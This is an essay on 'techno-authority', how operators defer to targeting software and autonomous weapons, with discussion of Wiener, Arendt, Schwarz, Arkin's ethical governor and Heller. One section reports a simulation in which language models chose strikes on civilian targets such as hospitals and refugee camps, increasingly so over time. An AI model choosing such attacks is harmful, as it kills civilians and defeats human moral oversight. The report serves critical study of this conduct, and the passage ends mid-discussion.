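# Techno-authority: how reliance on technical systems can displace human judgement in security and government

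## What techno-authority means and where the idea comes from

A technical system has techno-authority when people treat its output as settling a question that calls for human moral or political judgement, such as whom an army may kill or whether a court should keep a defendant in custody. Mathematicians, philosophers and historians have written about this since the early years of electronic computing, mostly without using the term.

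An officer in an operations room is looking at a screen. Software has compared drone video with phone records, drawn a box round a house and labelled it a recommended target. She has perhaps twenty seconds before the next recommendation appears. Nothing looks wrong, so she approves it. The decision is formally hers, but she has not asked herself whether the man inside is a fighter, who else is at home, or whether killing him would justify their deaths. If she approved the target because the software recommended it, the software has techno-authority over her. It would not have that authority if she had studied the video, checked it against what she knew of the street and reached the same conclusion, even though the log would record the same approval.

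The scene is invented, but similar equipment has been tested. In *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz describes a test flight of an MQ-9 Reaper drone carrying a pod that let it find and track a target, then propose it to the human operator. The US Department of Defense maintained at the time that a person would still decide whether to kill, but it was also working to have AI pre-select possible targets faster.

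Techno-authority depends on how people respond to a system, not on how accurate it is, so people can defer to a poor system and ignore an excellent one. It also depends on the kind of question involved. In *Computer Says No*, a Leiden doctoral thesis on technology in security work, Daan Weggemans (2025) describes a Belgian woman who set out on a one-hour drive to Brussels, followed her satellite navigation and ended up in Zagreb, 900 miles off her route. She deferred to the system by acting on its recommendation in place of her own assessment, even though the road signs had changed language more than once. But this was not techno-authority, because the way to Brussels is a matter of fact and her deference displaced no moral judgement. A judge who followed a risk score in the same way would be a case of techno-authority.

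### The military terms

The officer's software is a decision support system, which sorts information or recommends an action while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, calls selecting and attacking targets the "critical functions". The person who activates the weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike (ICRC, 2021). According to the ICRC (2026), armed forces already use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often with a human supervising. The ICRC warns of a trend towards loosening those limits.

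The kill chain is the military sequence from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. A person who must approve each action is in the loop, while one who supervises and can intervene is on the loop.

These labels describe a person's position in the decision process, but not whether she exercises judgement. The officer was in the loop, with a full veto, for all twenty seconds. A supervisor on the loop who has followed the radar picture all night and stops one engagement in fifty may be exercising much more judgement than she did. With an autonomous weapon, the deference, if there is any, comes earlier, when a commander activates it and relies on its programmed target profile instead of deciding what may be attacked. Weggemans excludes fully automated decisions from his study and examines the much larger set of cases in which a computer gives advice and a person signs off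 on the decision.

### Reasons to believe and reasons to act

An epistemic authority gives other people a reason to believe something, as when a patient believes the radiologist about the shadow on a scan. A practical authority gives them a reason to act that replaces their own weighing of the case. For example, a footballer sent off by the referee leaves the pitch even if he is sure the referee is wrong.

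The philosopher Benjamin Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, takes his definition of epistemic authority from Christoph Jäger. Roughly, A is an authority for a person S in some domain if S correctly believes that A is in a substantially better position than S to know the truth there and is able and prepared to help S find it. Lange thinks some AI systems qualify, provided that authority depends on reliability and does not require having beliefs.

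Lange sets out what philosophers call the track-record argument for deferring to a more reliable system. Suppose a system classifies vehicles correctly 95 times in 100, an analyst does so 80 times in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 23 vehicles in every 100, and the system will be right in 19 of those cases and the analyst in four. If she always follows the system, she will classify 95 correctly. If she settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, she will classify 87 or 88 correctly. Giving her own opinion equal weight therefore makes her less accurate, which is the case for letting the system's output replace her own reasons altogether. Lange calls this position AI preemptionism.

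He rejects it, and the four vehicles show why. If the analyst can tell which they are, perhaps because she saw a school bus on that road yesterday and the system had no record of it, she can beat 95. So on Lange's view, she should treat the output as a weighty reason among her other reasons. She defers by default, but withholds or revisits her deference if the question falls outside the system's validated domain, if there is evidence of bias or recurring error, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if she has independent grounds that the system plausibly did not take into account. This seems right as an account of belief, but twenty seconds is little time to check all these conditions.

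The officer also has to weigh the possible outcomes of an attack. Let *p* be the probability that the man in the house is a fighter, *B* the value of hitting a fighter and *C* the harm of killing a civilian. On a simple reckoning, an attack is worth making only if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). If a civilian death weighs nine times as much as a successful hit, the threshold is 0.9. If it weighs ninety-nine times as much, it is 0.99. A reading of 0.95 supports the attack on the first weighting and rules it out on the second, and better sensors cannot determine *C*. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, obliges attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid excessive civilian harm, but it does not give a numerical weighting. When the screen shows "recommended target" instead of a probability, somebody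 has already chosen a weighting, and the officer probably does not know who.

A machine could be an authority on what to do as well as on facts. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whose work on authority Lange cites for the track-record argument, held that a person should follow a directive when doing so would help her comply better with the reasons that already apply to her, including moral ones, than judging for herself would. If officers who follow the software kill fewer civilians than officers who trust their instincts, they have a moral reason to follow it, and the definition of techno-authority doesn't rule this out. Someone would still have to count the deaths and decide that deaths are the right measure.

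Raz also required that the matter not be one where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Most people would say that choosing a spouse is such a matter, however good the matching algorithm. People who think the same of deciding to kill a stranger will object to techno-authority in war even where the machine performs well, while those who don't will want to know its error rates.

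People can also obey a system without believing it. Weggemans quotes a tourist who cycled into an Amsterdam motorway tunnel because the navigation showed a cycle lane, although he remembered seeing the red signs and thinking that he was not allowed in. An officer may likewise doubt a system's recommendation but approve it because she would have to explain a refusal to her superior, but not an approval. She then treats the system as a practical authority but hardly as an epistemic one.

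### Delegation, technocracy and ordinary tools

A commander who delegates a task to a subordinate sets the terms, can take the task back and still answers for the result. Armed forces can delegate to machines in much the same way, when engineers have tested a device for a defined job and someone entitled to accept the risk has done so. Techno-authority can develop without anyone deciding that a system should make decisions, even around software whose manual describes it as purely advisory.

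Technocracy is rule by experts, people whom a parliament can summon, question and replace. Under techno-authority, an officer obeys a program rather than an expert, and may have no idea who wrote it. The two probably reinforce each other. Schwarz argues in *On the new demise of ethics* that when moral reasoning becomes sufficiently technical in form, hard choices come to look like work for specialists.

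Using a calculator to multiply 17 by 23 is ordinary tool use, since the user hands over only the arithmetic. Weggemans objects to the common view that all technology is like this, a neutral instrument that is good or bad depending on how people use it, because that view overlooks how devices affect their users. He does not count every artefact as a possible authority, however. A computer differs from spectacles or an axe because it produces messages, which people can accept as they would accept an instruction.

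The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* traces a shift from the early, negative outlook of Martin Heidegger and his contemporaries to a more neutral view, in which technology mediates between people and the world. On the neutral view, a well-made display might sharpen the officer's judgement as easily as displace it, so the effect has to be studied case by case.

### Other names for the same argument

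The word "techno-authority" has no settled origin. Schwarz's book *Death Machines* (2018) is an obvious place to look, but Archambault's review in *International Affairs* (2019) summarises its theme in different terms, saying that administration takes the place of politics and that violent technologies come to look like solutions to political problems. The nearest wording is in Schwarz's article *Technology and moral vacuums in just war theorising* (2018), which objects to "undue deference to technological authority". A post on the ICRC's blog (2018) refers to "the social power of digital technology".

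Weggemans prefers the term "digital authority", which he defines as the capacity of digital technologies to produce output that people accept out of trust and respect, or act as if they did. His term is wider, since it includes the driver in Zagreb. Citing Hannah Arendt, he quotes the historian Theodor Mommsen's description of the Roman concept of *auctoritas* as more than advice and less than command. People who defer to an authority do so without proof or threat, presuming that a good argument exists and that someone could produce it on request. Weggemans suggests that users readily presume this of computers because they imagine a great volume of data behind every output. If a user asks for the argument and gets it, any influence on her from then on is persuasion rather than authority.

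### Wiener, Anders, Arendt and Porter

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave an early version of the moral warning in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1954). He compared a machine that learns to the genie of the folk tales, because it can make decisions that its owner would not have made or could not accept. Anyone who passes his responsibility to such a machine, he wrote, will "cast his responsibility to the winds" and find it coming back to him. Wiener accepted that people might let a machine decide if they had first examined the laws of its action and knew that it would act on principles acceptable to them. Users who cannot inspect a system's workings would find this condition hard to meet.

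Later writers on AI sometimes forget that he also applied this point to organisations. He described bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations as "machines of flesh and blood" whenever they use people as cogs and levers rather than as responsible human beings. On this account, the officer could already have been part of a machine before anyone installed the software.

Six years later, he was more worried that people would react to machines too slowly. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the assumption that a machine must remain subject to people because people made it. He cited draughts programs that could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Such programs had strategies that their makers did not foresee, and they ran much faster than anyone could follow. Human criticism of a machine might therefore have no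 effect until long after it was relevant.

An operator can fail to intervene even with a working off switch, because she may lack the information she needs to know when to press it. Wiener compared this failure to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be perfectly sound but he cannot stand because he does not sense his body's position. Wiener also considered a learning machine that controls the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real wars, so its builders would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might secure "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing national survival.

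A crew can lose control of a system they thoroughly distrust, because the event is over before they have understood it. The 1960 paper is therefore strictly about speed and opacity rather than respect for the machine, and the 1954 book is the better precursor to techno-authority. The two problems are still connected, because an officer who has had no time to form a view has nothing to weigh against the system's recommendation.

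In 1956, in the first volume of *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Man"), the German philosopher Günther Anders suggested why people might welcome the arrangement. He described "Promethean shame", the feeling of being inferior to the things we have made. Manufacturers can repair their products and bring out better ones every year, while human beings are born with limited powers and decay. Anders called computers that render decisions "oracle machines" and, in Schwarz's translation, "electronic conscience automatons". They take over responsibility while the human being stands aside and washes his hands of it, "both relieved and triumphant in equal parts". He argued that such machines leave out whatever cannot be converted into data, so the destruction of human life has to be entered as a profit or loss.

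This relief makes deference attractive even to someone who knows that the machine is fallible. Schwarz builds on this idea when she writes that unsettled people look to technical systems for "authority and absolution". But Anders offered no evidence that operators feel ashamed in front of their equipment, and many people get angry at their computers and ignore them.

Hannah Arendt thought the problem lay in people's reliance on having rules. In a remark that Schwarz quotes, she says people get used less to the content of their rules than to "the possession of the rules under which to subsume particulars". She had in mind how readily respectable Germans exchanged one moral code for its opposite under Hitler. They were used to having a code, and the new one met that need as well as the old. For Arendt, judgement is the capacity to look at a particular case and say that it is wrong without deducing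 this from a rule. An officer who asks only whether a target meets the listed criteria is not using that capacity, whether the list is on a screen or on paper. Software applies the rules faster and makes them harder to see. It can also decide which cases fall under them, which used to be the one step left to the clerk.

The case for rules is that unaided judgement has a poor record too. Officials play favourites and soldiers panic. The historian Theodore Porter took this seriously in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), but he argued that officials adopt strict numerical procedures when outsiders distrust them and they lack the standing to defend their own judgement. In his account, awe of machines has little to do with it. His best-known case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. Under pressure from Congress, rival agencies and hostile private interests, the Corps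 made its cost-benefit analysis increasingly uniform. Groups with a more secure position kept more room for judgement. Nineteenth-century British actuaries told a parliamentary committee that their work rested on a skill no formula could capture, and the French state's elite engineers calculated a great deal without letting fixed rules bind their discretion.

A number protects a weak official because it seems not to depend on his own judgement. Porter saw this as more than a trick, since a public that suspects favouritism has good reason to ask for a rule. His account also suggests that techno-authority is more likely in offices that must justify themselves to suspicious outsiders than among people who are dazzled by technology. The officer may approve the box without much faith in the software, because "the system recommended it" will stand up better at an inquiry than her own hunch.

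## The argument that machines gain authority by seeming to solve moral problems

Few people would say outright that a computer understands killing, so it takes some explaining why a computer might seem like the right authority on whom to kill. Schwarz offers an explanation in *Silicon Valley Goes to War* and returns to it in *On the new demise of ethics*. She does not number her steps, but they run roughly as follows:

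1. War raises moral questions that have no correct answer.
2. A computer can process only what somebody has turned into numbers.
3. A moral question that somebody has turned into numbers appears to have a correct answer.
4. Whoever computes that answer best then looks like the right one to decide.
5. So people hand the judgement over, and with less practice they get worse at it.

Schwarz thinks machines seem to solve moral problems but don't actually solve them. On her account, a more accurate system could make matters worse because it would seem even better suited to decide. Her claims about war and computers can be argued by reasoning alone, but her claims about how people react to numbers are psychological and need evidence about people.

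### Turning moral questions into numbers

Schwarz asks how many innocent people an army may kill to achieve a goal, and says there is no easy answer. She thinks moral questions often have no answer, only better or worse decisions for which somebody has to take responsibility.

Many moral questions in war have a correct answer. A soldier may not shoot a prisoner, and further reflection won't change that. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on autonomous weapons, Renic and Schwarz accept that the law of war is valuable because human judgement has so often failed to restrain people. They write that rules such as the protection of prisoners hold whatever the pressures of the moment. The claim that there is "no correct answer" can therefore apply only to a smaller class of cases, and even there the phrase is ambiguous. If the intelligence is too thin to show whether the man in a house is a fighter,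 a correct answer exists but nobody knows it, and better sensors would help. Schwarz's argument depends on a different kind of case, in which two officers could know every fact about a bridge and still disagree about whether destroying it is worth six civilian lives.

Schwarz's wording also creates a difficulty, because if some decisions are better than others, a system could in principle make fewer bad ones, even where no decision is uniquely right. Essays, for example, have no single correct mark, but some markers are still more consistent than others. The lack of a correct answer therefore doesn't show that a machine shouldn't decide. Schwarz fills this gap with a claim about responsibility, that a person who decides to kill has to feel the weight of the decision and live with the chance that she was wrong. That may well be true, but it doesn't depend on whether the question has a correct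 answer.

Her claim about computers is easiest to see in image recognition, which Renic and Schwarz describe. The software receives a picture as numbers for the brightness and colour of each pixel. Engineers train it on pictures that people have labelled, for example as "enemy", until it picks out features that help to sort them. It then gives each new picture a category and a confidence percentage. The software processes a man with a rifle as a pattern that resembles other patterns. The calculation leaves out whether he carries the rifle to guard his sheep, unless somebody collected data on that.

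This describes a vision system well, but it fits language models less well because they accept ordinary prose. An officer can give one a paragraph about a village's quarrel with the local militia without anybody scoring the village first. The model still turns the words into numbers internally, but nobody has to decide in advance which facts count. The claim still applies to the output, since the paragraph must eventually become a recommendation to attack or not to attack.

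People can reduce a war to numbers without AI. Renic and Schwarz recount that US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, a former Ford executive, believed enough data would make the Vietnam War controllable, and that the body count became the statistic that mattered. Troops under pressure to raise it treated anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes as a potential enemy. Nobody ever fully counted the civilian dead. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that a model that assumes war is entirely calculable can also serve as a cover for institutional power. Schwarz similarly warns that whoever controls the variables can adjust them to suit their own interests.

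Schwarz's main example of how a number can make a moral question look settled is the Moral Machine, an online game built by researchers at MIT. Players saw a cartoon of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed, and chose whether the people on the crossing or the people in the car would die. In one version, a large man and a criminal were on the crossing, and the passengers included an elderly woman and a male doctor. People in 233 countries and territories made nearly 40 million of these choices. The researchers said that policymakers should not simply follow the results, and Schwarz grants that they claimed only to be surveying opinion. But she worries that readers will mistake a popular answer for a considered one, especially when the project has "moral" in its name.

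That is a reasonable worry, but the survey also found that preferences differ between countries and cultures, so it is unlikely to have been published to show that the question has one answer. Numbers can reveal disagreement as well as hide it. Much probably depends on how a system displays its results, since a probability leaves an officer with something to decide and the label "recommended target" doesn't. Schwarz does not cite an experiment that compares the two displays.

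Nuclear deterrence supports Schwarz's argument better. As she describes it, Cold War theorists assumed that all parties were rational and that the consequences of their actions were more or less predictable, and then used expected utility to find the best outcome. The calculation depended on a threat to destroy a civilisation, but someone could check every line of it without questioning that threat.

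### Handing over the decision

Being best at a calculation qualifies someone to decide only if the calculation covers what matters. People who sell or defend weapons often ignore this condition. Schwarz (2016), in *Prescription drones*, examines the habit of describing drones as surgical, ethical and wise. Hitting the chosen spot can make a missile surgical, but not wise, because wisdom concerns which spot to choose. She found a more recent example at a 2024 AI exhibition in Washington, where a panel with military, government and industry backgrounds predicted that AI-enabled weapons would make future wars devastating but also precise and humane. The head of a company that specialises in offensive targeting told the audience that people like him were the real peace activists.

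This shows what salesmen say, but officers may not believe them. Schwarz relies on research by the engineer Missy Cummings on automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what it omits, despite contrary evidence. But psychologists have also documented algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. So people sometimes, but not inevitably, move from "it calculates best" to "it should decide". Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, instead locates the danger in commanders who use such systems as a pretext, which they can do without being impressed by the machine.

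The claim about lost skill has the least evidence behind it. Cummings lists skill degradation among the costs of decision support systems. Schwarz extends this to moral skill, borrowing the phrase "ethical muscle memory" from David Whetham, a military ethicist who argues that people do the right thing more easily if they have worked through similar situations beforehand. This is plausible, since doctors and pilots rehearse emergencies for the same reason, but it is an inference from one kind of skill to another. Schwarz cites no study that measured how operators reasoned about killing before and after working with such a system. She also acknowledges that most research on how interfaces shape behaviour concerns commercial products and that too little covers the military.

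Soldiers may also have had little practice in moral judgement to lose. A gunner who fired at map coordinates in 1916 did not deliberate about each shell. If moral judgement in war has mostly belonged to a few commanders and the occasional soldier who refused an order, researchers should look for the decline among them.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, of Georgia Tech, has tried to build moral restraint into armed unmanned systems with a software module called the "ethical governor". Schwarz describes a design that Arkin published with Patrick Ulam, in which the module checks a proposed use of lethal force against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may shoot on a particular mission. A rather crude set of boxes on the operator's screen shows whether permission to fire is granted or denied. A tab marked "More Info" gives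 the reason, for instance that the rules prohibit damage to cultural property. The operator and a second operator can together override a denial by entering a validation key, after which the system may fire and both of them are responsible. They may have very little time to read the information and decide.

This is a hard case for Schwarz because Arkin seems to have anticipated most of her complaints. The operator gets a reason, can disagree, and remains answerable. The module also makes firing harder, since going against its advice takes two people and a key. If deferring to a machine is ever harmless, it ought to be harmless when the machine's output is not to shoot.

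Schwarz objects that the module contains only codable rules, so it would not catch a system that had mistaken a man laying down his weapon for a legitimate target, or one whose settings allowed too many civilian deaths. She is right, but her objection applies to the module's permissions, not its denials. A mistaken permission can kill a family, whereas a mistaken denial loses the army a target, though that can also lead to the deaths of its own soldiers. "Permission granted" means that the software has found no violation on its list, and a hurried operator may well read it as moral clearance. Arkin could meet part of the objection by having the screen show only violations.

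Schwarz also objects that the operator knows little about what is happening on the ground. That is true, but it would be equally true of an operator at the same screen without the governor. Schwarz doesn't compare operators who have the governor with operators who don't, which is the comparison that would be useful. Her complaint that the title of Arkin and Ulam's report, *Overriding Ethical Constraints in Lethal Autonomous Systems*, treats ethics as a constraint to engineer away is also weak, because the laws of war are constraints. Her prediction that the operator will end up as a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they barely controlled, is more serious.

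Arkin's 2009 book goes further and includes an artificial version of guilt, a function that does some of what remorse does in people, though the robot would feel nothing. A designer might reasonably want a machine to become more cautious after a mistake, but calling this guilt is odd, since much of what people want from a guilty person is for him to feel bad about what he did.

### Systematic killing

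Arkin argues that robots need not have emotions, such as anger and frustration, that cloud soldiers' judgement. Renic and Schwarz wrote *Crimes of Dispassion* partly in answer to this. They accept that soldiers murder out of rage and fear, but argue that some of the worst killing in history was dispassionate. In the Boer War, British forces swept the countryside in organised drives and measured their success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. The SS sorted camp inmates with coloured triangles. Renic and Schwarz say that autonomous weapons are not morally close to genocide, and that most systematic organisation, including the rules of war, is unobjectionable. They are interested in how such killing was organised, and in whether milder forms of the same process occur elsewhere.

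The psychologist Herbert Kelman's work on how moral inhibitions against violence weaken offers one explanation of how ordinary people come to take part in killing. One way is authorisation, in which a legitimate authority orders or tolerates the killing and people stop applying their own standards. Routinisation leaves fewer moments when anyone has to decide, so people attend to the details of the task and not to its meaning. Dehumanisation excludes the victims from the group to whom moral rules apply. Kelman thought dehumanisation also damages the perpetrator, because he no longer acts on his own values.

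Renic and Schwarz argue that with autonomous weapons, authorisation can come from the machine's apparent neutrality and superiority rather than from a superior officer, which leaves people of every rank less able to challenge it. This is very close to techno-authority, though they don't use the term. The task becomes routine when it is divided among designers, programmers, commanders and operators, none of whom sees the whole. The weapon can only classify a human target as an object.

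The US drone programme is their most useful example, because people still made the decisions. Officials first justified the strikes as a response to confirmed terrorists at the highest level. As the killing became routine, standards slipped. An intelligence source told a reporter that analysts following a man would stop using his name and call him a "selector". Barack Obama later said the machinery had become too easy to use, and that he had to impose reforms to remind everyone that "this isn't target practice".

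Obama's remark supports the argument about routine, but it also describes somebody noticing the problem and changing the system. This is one advantage of having a system, since new instructions can't reform the rage of thousands of individual soldiers. Renic and Schwarz's definition also makes their conclusion easier to reach. They define "intensified systematization" as violence in which calculation, classification and optimisation for the act of elimination become paramount, and a process optimised for elimination will of course be dangerous. Arkin's governor is a system too, but he designed it to block some attacks, and the Boer War and Vietnam provide little evidence about systems of that kind. Their better reply is that armies are paying for speed and lethality, and that a governor would have to work inside a programme with those aims.

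### The case for letting the machine decide

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argues that it is rational to let someone else's decision replace one's own when following it helps one comply better with one's own reasons. This condition is known as the normal justification thesis, and Raz combines it with two other claims. An authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. When an authority is legitimate, its directive replaces the subject's weighing of those reasons instead of being one more reason to weigh.

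This reverses Schwarz's last step when applied to Arkin's governor. Suppose that officers who treat its denials as binding kill fewer civilians than officers who consider each denial on its merits, because the second group reason their way into overriding some denials they should have heeded. Then an officer who defers takes her moral reasons more seriously than a colleague who thinks each denial through, even if he feels the weight of his decisions more keenly, because her deference spares more civilians.

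On Raz's account, authority also varies by person and topic. An expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, though her neighbours are. Similarly, a system could have authority over a tired lieutenant on whether a vehicle is an ambulance, less over an analyst who has watched that road for a month, and none over either of them on whether the war is worth fighting. Elsewhere Raz held that an authoritative directive must be, or at least be presented as, somebody's view of what the subject should do. Because a program has no views, someone who follows Raz closely might say that the authority belongs to whoever set the rules, and that the operator is entitled to know who that was.

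Showing that a machine meets the thesis's condition takes evidence. The best-known evidence that formulas can beat experts comes from psychology. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, published in 2000 by William Grove and colleagues, pooled 136 studies comparing expert judgement with a mechanical procedure, such as a statistical formula or a fixed rule, in predicting human health and behaviour. On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10 per cent more accurate. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical method did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, the experts did so in 6 to 16 per cent, and the two were about equal in the rest. Experienced judges had no special advantage. The experts did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview, where one would expect human insight to help.

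These results are strong evidence against the assumption that an experienced professional must predict better than a formula, but they do not apply directly to targeting. In each study, the researchers could check the predictions against an outcome, whereas an army often never learns who was in the building. The patients were not trying to fool the formula, as a fighter may be. The studies also tested only predictions, so the results are relevant to whether the man is a fighter, but not to how many of his neighbours an army may kill to reach him.

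### Heller and his critics

Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international law, argues for autonomous weapons in his 2023 article *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He describes how biases affect soldiers' decisions. Soldiers overrate whatever comes easily to mind, ignore base rates, stick to first impressions, look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, and rely on stereotypes. Training in statistical reasoning helps a little with simple tasks, but researchers have hardly tested it in complex settings. In his view, some central requirements of the law of war, such as identifying combatants and recognising surrender, involve little more than object recognition. He concludes that in complying with that law, "humans are the problem, not the solution".

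Renic and Schwarz's *Crimes of Dispassion* itself contains some support for this. It cites a study by Larry Lewis which found that human misidentification caused close to half of the civilian casualties US forces inflicted in Afghanistan.

Heller also denies that autonomous weapons decide anything. He argues that they carry out rules people wrote, as older weapons did. He mentions the Mark 46 torpedo and the CAPTOR mine, along with "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot into an area without knowing who is there. He challenges critics of autonomous weapons by arguing that a ban based on duty or dignity rather than consequences would apply even if the weapons reduced civilian deaths and suffering.

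In their 2025 reply in the same journal, Schwarz and Renic say that no critic they know of believes people in war are mostly good. They also argue that writing a rule in advance is different from deciding to kill the person in front of you, and Heller grants that nobody can know beforehand every target an autonomous weapon will engage. They add that a soldier who fires into a hedge, as in reconnaissance by fire, still understands what it is to kill someone. No doubt the soldier does, but the people behind the hedge die without anyone having judged them individually. Anyone who thinks killing is permissible only after individual judgement should therefore object to reconnaissance by fire as well.

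Their objections to Heller's evidence are stronger. To support his confidence in machine vision, he cites a figure of 94.78 per cent accuracy from Malong Technologies' company material and a claim of nearly 95 per cent certainty for PatScan, a weapon detector. The PatScan figure comes from a promotional video about finding concealed weapons in places such as hotels and shopping malls. Suppose that 2,000 people walk down a street, 20 of them armed, and that a detector is right about 95 per cent of the armed people and 95 per cent of the unarmed. It will flag 19 armed people and 99 unarmed people, so only about one in six of the people it flags is armed. An officer who saw "95% accurate" and fired would be ignoring the base rate, which is one of the biases Heller himself lists.

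Schwarz and Renic also argue that the comparison should be with weapons as armies use them, not with an imagined system of perfect rationality. They cite an account of Project Maven, a US program for finding targets, in which people signed off as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. They take this as a sign of what such systems do to human judgement. Heller could accept the figure and argue for removing the person, because someone who approves a target every 45 seconds protects nobody, and his article already warns that having a human on the loop is not a complete solution. But the figure is at least as good an argument for slowing approvals down.

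Schwarz and Renic regard the belief that autonomous weapons will one day outperform people morally as an article of faith, which seems fair on the evidence they discuss. But their own claim that war fought with these weapons will be less humane is also a forecast. They support it with known weaknesses of machine learning, such as its unreliability on data unlike its training data. Heller can reply that some of these weaknesses will shrink, which Schwarz and Renic admit.

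### Language models in a simulated war

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested how three language models choose targets. In each simulation, one model played all six fictional nations in a 14-turn air war. On each turn, a nation could choose up to three of 30 actions. Fifteen were steps short of an attack, such as diplomacy and cyber operations. The other 15 were strikes, with five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on plainly civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, ten each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

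| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The only statistically reliable difference in the number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. The dual-use figures did not differ reliably, and the setting mattered much less than the model. Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on three historical strikes on that kind of target. The estimates ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so the models chose more harmful targets as the war went on.

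A run allowed at most 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target less than 2 per cent of the time if its nations took all of them. That is still bad, because the menu named the targets, so a model could not have picked a civilian one by misreading an image. Drinkall admits that a menu in which half the options were strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that the casualty figures are useful only for comparing models. All three models were general-purpose products with no military training, and their makers have since replaced them.

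The benchmark also has no human players, so it can't show whether the models comply with the law better or worse than officers would. Staff officers in a seminar room would presumably avoid the civilian targets, but Heller's argument is about frightened people in combat. The results do count against the assumption that a machine follows the law because it feels no fear or anger. These models felt neither, and each of them chose plainly civilian targets in some runs.

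Arkin's governor would have stopped every one of those strikes with a one-line rule, because the menu had already labelled the targets. On a battlefield, the difficulty would be recognising a refugee camp in the first place, which Drinkall did not test. The results are therefore evidence against letting a language model plan attacks unchecked, and if anything they strengthen the case for passing its plans through a simple rule-based filter.

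### Performance, and whether it is the right test

Heller and his critics disagree about whether machines will comply with the law of war better than people do, and about whether better compliance would settle whether to use them.

Evidence could narrow the disagreement about performance. A trial would have to give the same cases to people, to machines and to people working with machines, then check their answers against what was really there. Grove and colleagues compared people with machines, but in fields far from war. Drinkall's evidence covers only machines, and Lewis's Afghan figure covers only people. Even a perfect trial would work only for questions with an answer to check, such as whether a vehicle was an ambulance. If it scored decisions about how many civilian deaths were acceptable, it would measure agreement with whoever wrote the marking scheme. Schwarz's claim that war poses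 questions without a correct answer matters most here, because it limits what a performance test can cover.

No trial could settle whether performance is the right test of ethical action. A post on the University of Oxford's politics blog argues that an ethical governor would not act ethically even if its results were better than a human being's. The author points out that a stone also acts in accordance with the law against killing, and nobody gives it credit. Ethics begins with judgement, the capacity to choose between meaningful alternatives and answer for the choice. A drone pilot in Nevada has this capacity, and may watch a man with his family for days before firing. The engineers who write a governor only set out what it may do, without judging anyone in particular. The author ends by asking whether people will some day claim a right to be killed by human hands.

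Comparing a governor to a stone is not quite fair, since a governor gives different results for a museum and a bunker, but the author is right that it cannot be held responsible for them. It is harder to say how much this should weigh against a life. Suppose a sound trial found that units with autonomous weapons killed half as many civilians. Schwarz and Renic say that warfare cannot be judged solely by technical effectiveness, and the word "solely" suggests that the result would count for something. Elsewhere in the same reply, they describe autonomous machines as intrinsically evil instruments of killing, which implies that it would count for nothing. The civilians who would die under a ban might reasonably ask why a stranger's moral agency, or their own right to be killed by a human, should matter more than their survival.

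The critics' best support in Raz is his exception for matters that people should decide for themselves, but it doesn't fit military strikes well. The exception is most persuasive where the person who decides also bears the consequences, as in choosing a spouse, and in a strike somebody else bears them. The critics would do better to say that a society needs people who have to answer for its killing, because without them nobody would object when the rules themselves were wrong. Losing those objections would also be a consequence, but a slow one that a six-month count of casualties would miss.

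Someone could believe both that performance matters and that a machine's approval is never enough reason to kill. An army that took this view might treat the governor's denials as binding but give its permissions no weight, so officers would have to find their own reasons for every attack. The army would lose some legitimate targets and a good deal of speed, which is what most buyers want these systems for.

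## How decisions about killing were turned into calculations

US planners were calculating the likely civilian harm from air strikes well before armies had AI to recommend targets. They base this collateral damage estimate on the weapon, the buildings near the target and the number of people likely to be inside them, and the result affects who may approve the strike. US intelligence agencies later used a different calculation to look for targets, scoring phone users by how closely their habits resembled a terrorist's. The political scientist John Emery, in *Probabilities towards death*, argues that calculations like these replaced practical moral judgement in US military decisions.

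### From a circle on a map to a casualty count

Planners used to draw a circle round a target to show a bomb's estimated blast, then check which civilians might be inside it. A few weeks before the invasion of Iraq, The Seattle Times' *'Bugsplat' computer program aims to limit civilian deaths at targets* (2003) described the replacement, a program whose blob-shaped images looked like squashed insects. According to *"BUGSPLAT" PREDICTS BOMBS' IMPACT* (2003), a notice on Military.com, the program accounted for the terrain, the size and shape of the weapon and the altitude of release.

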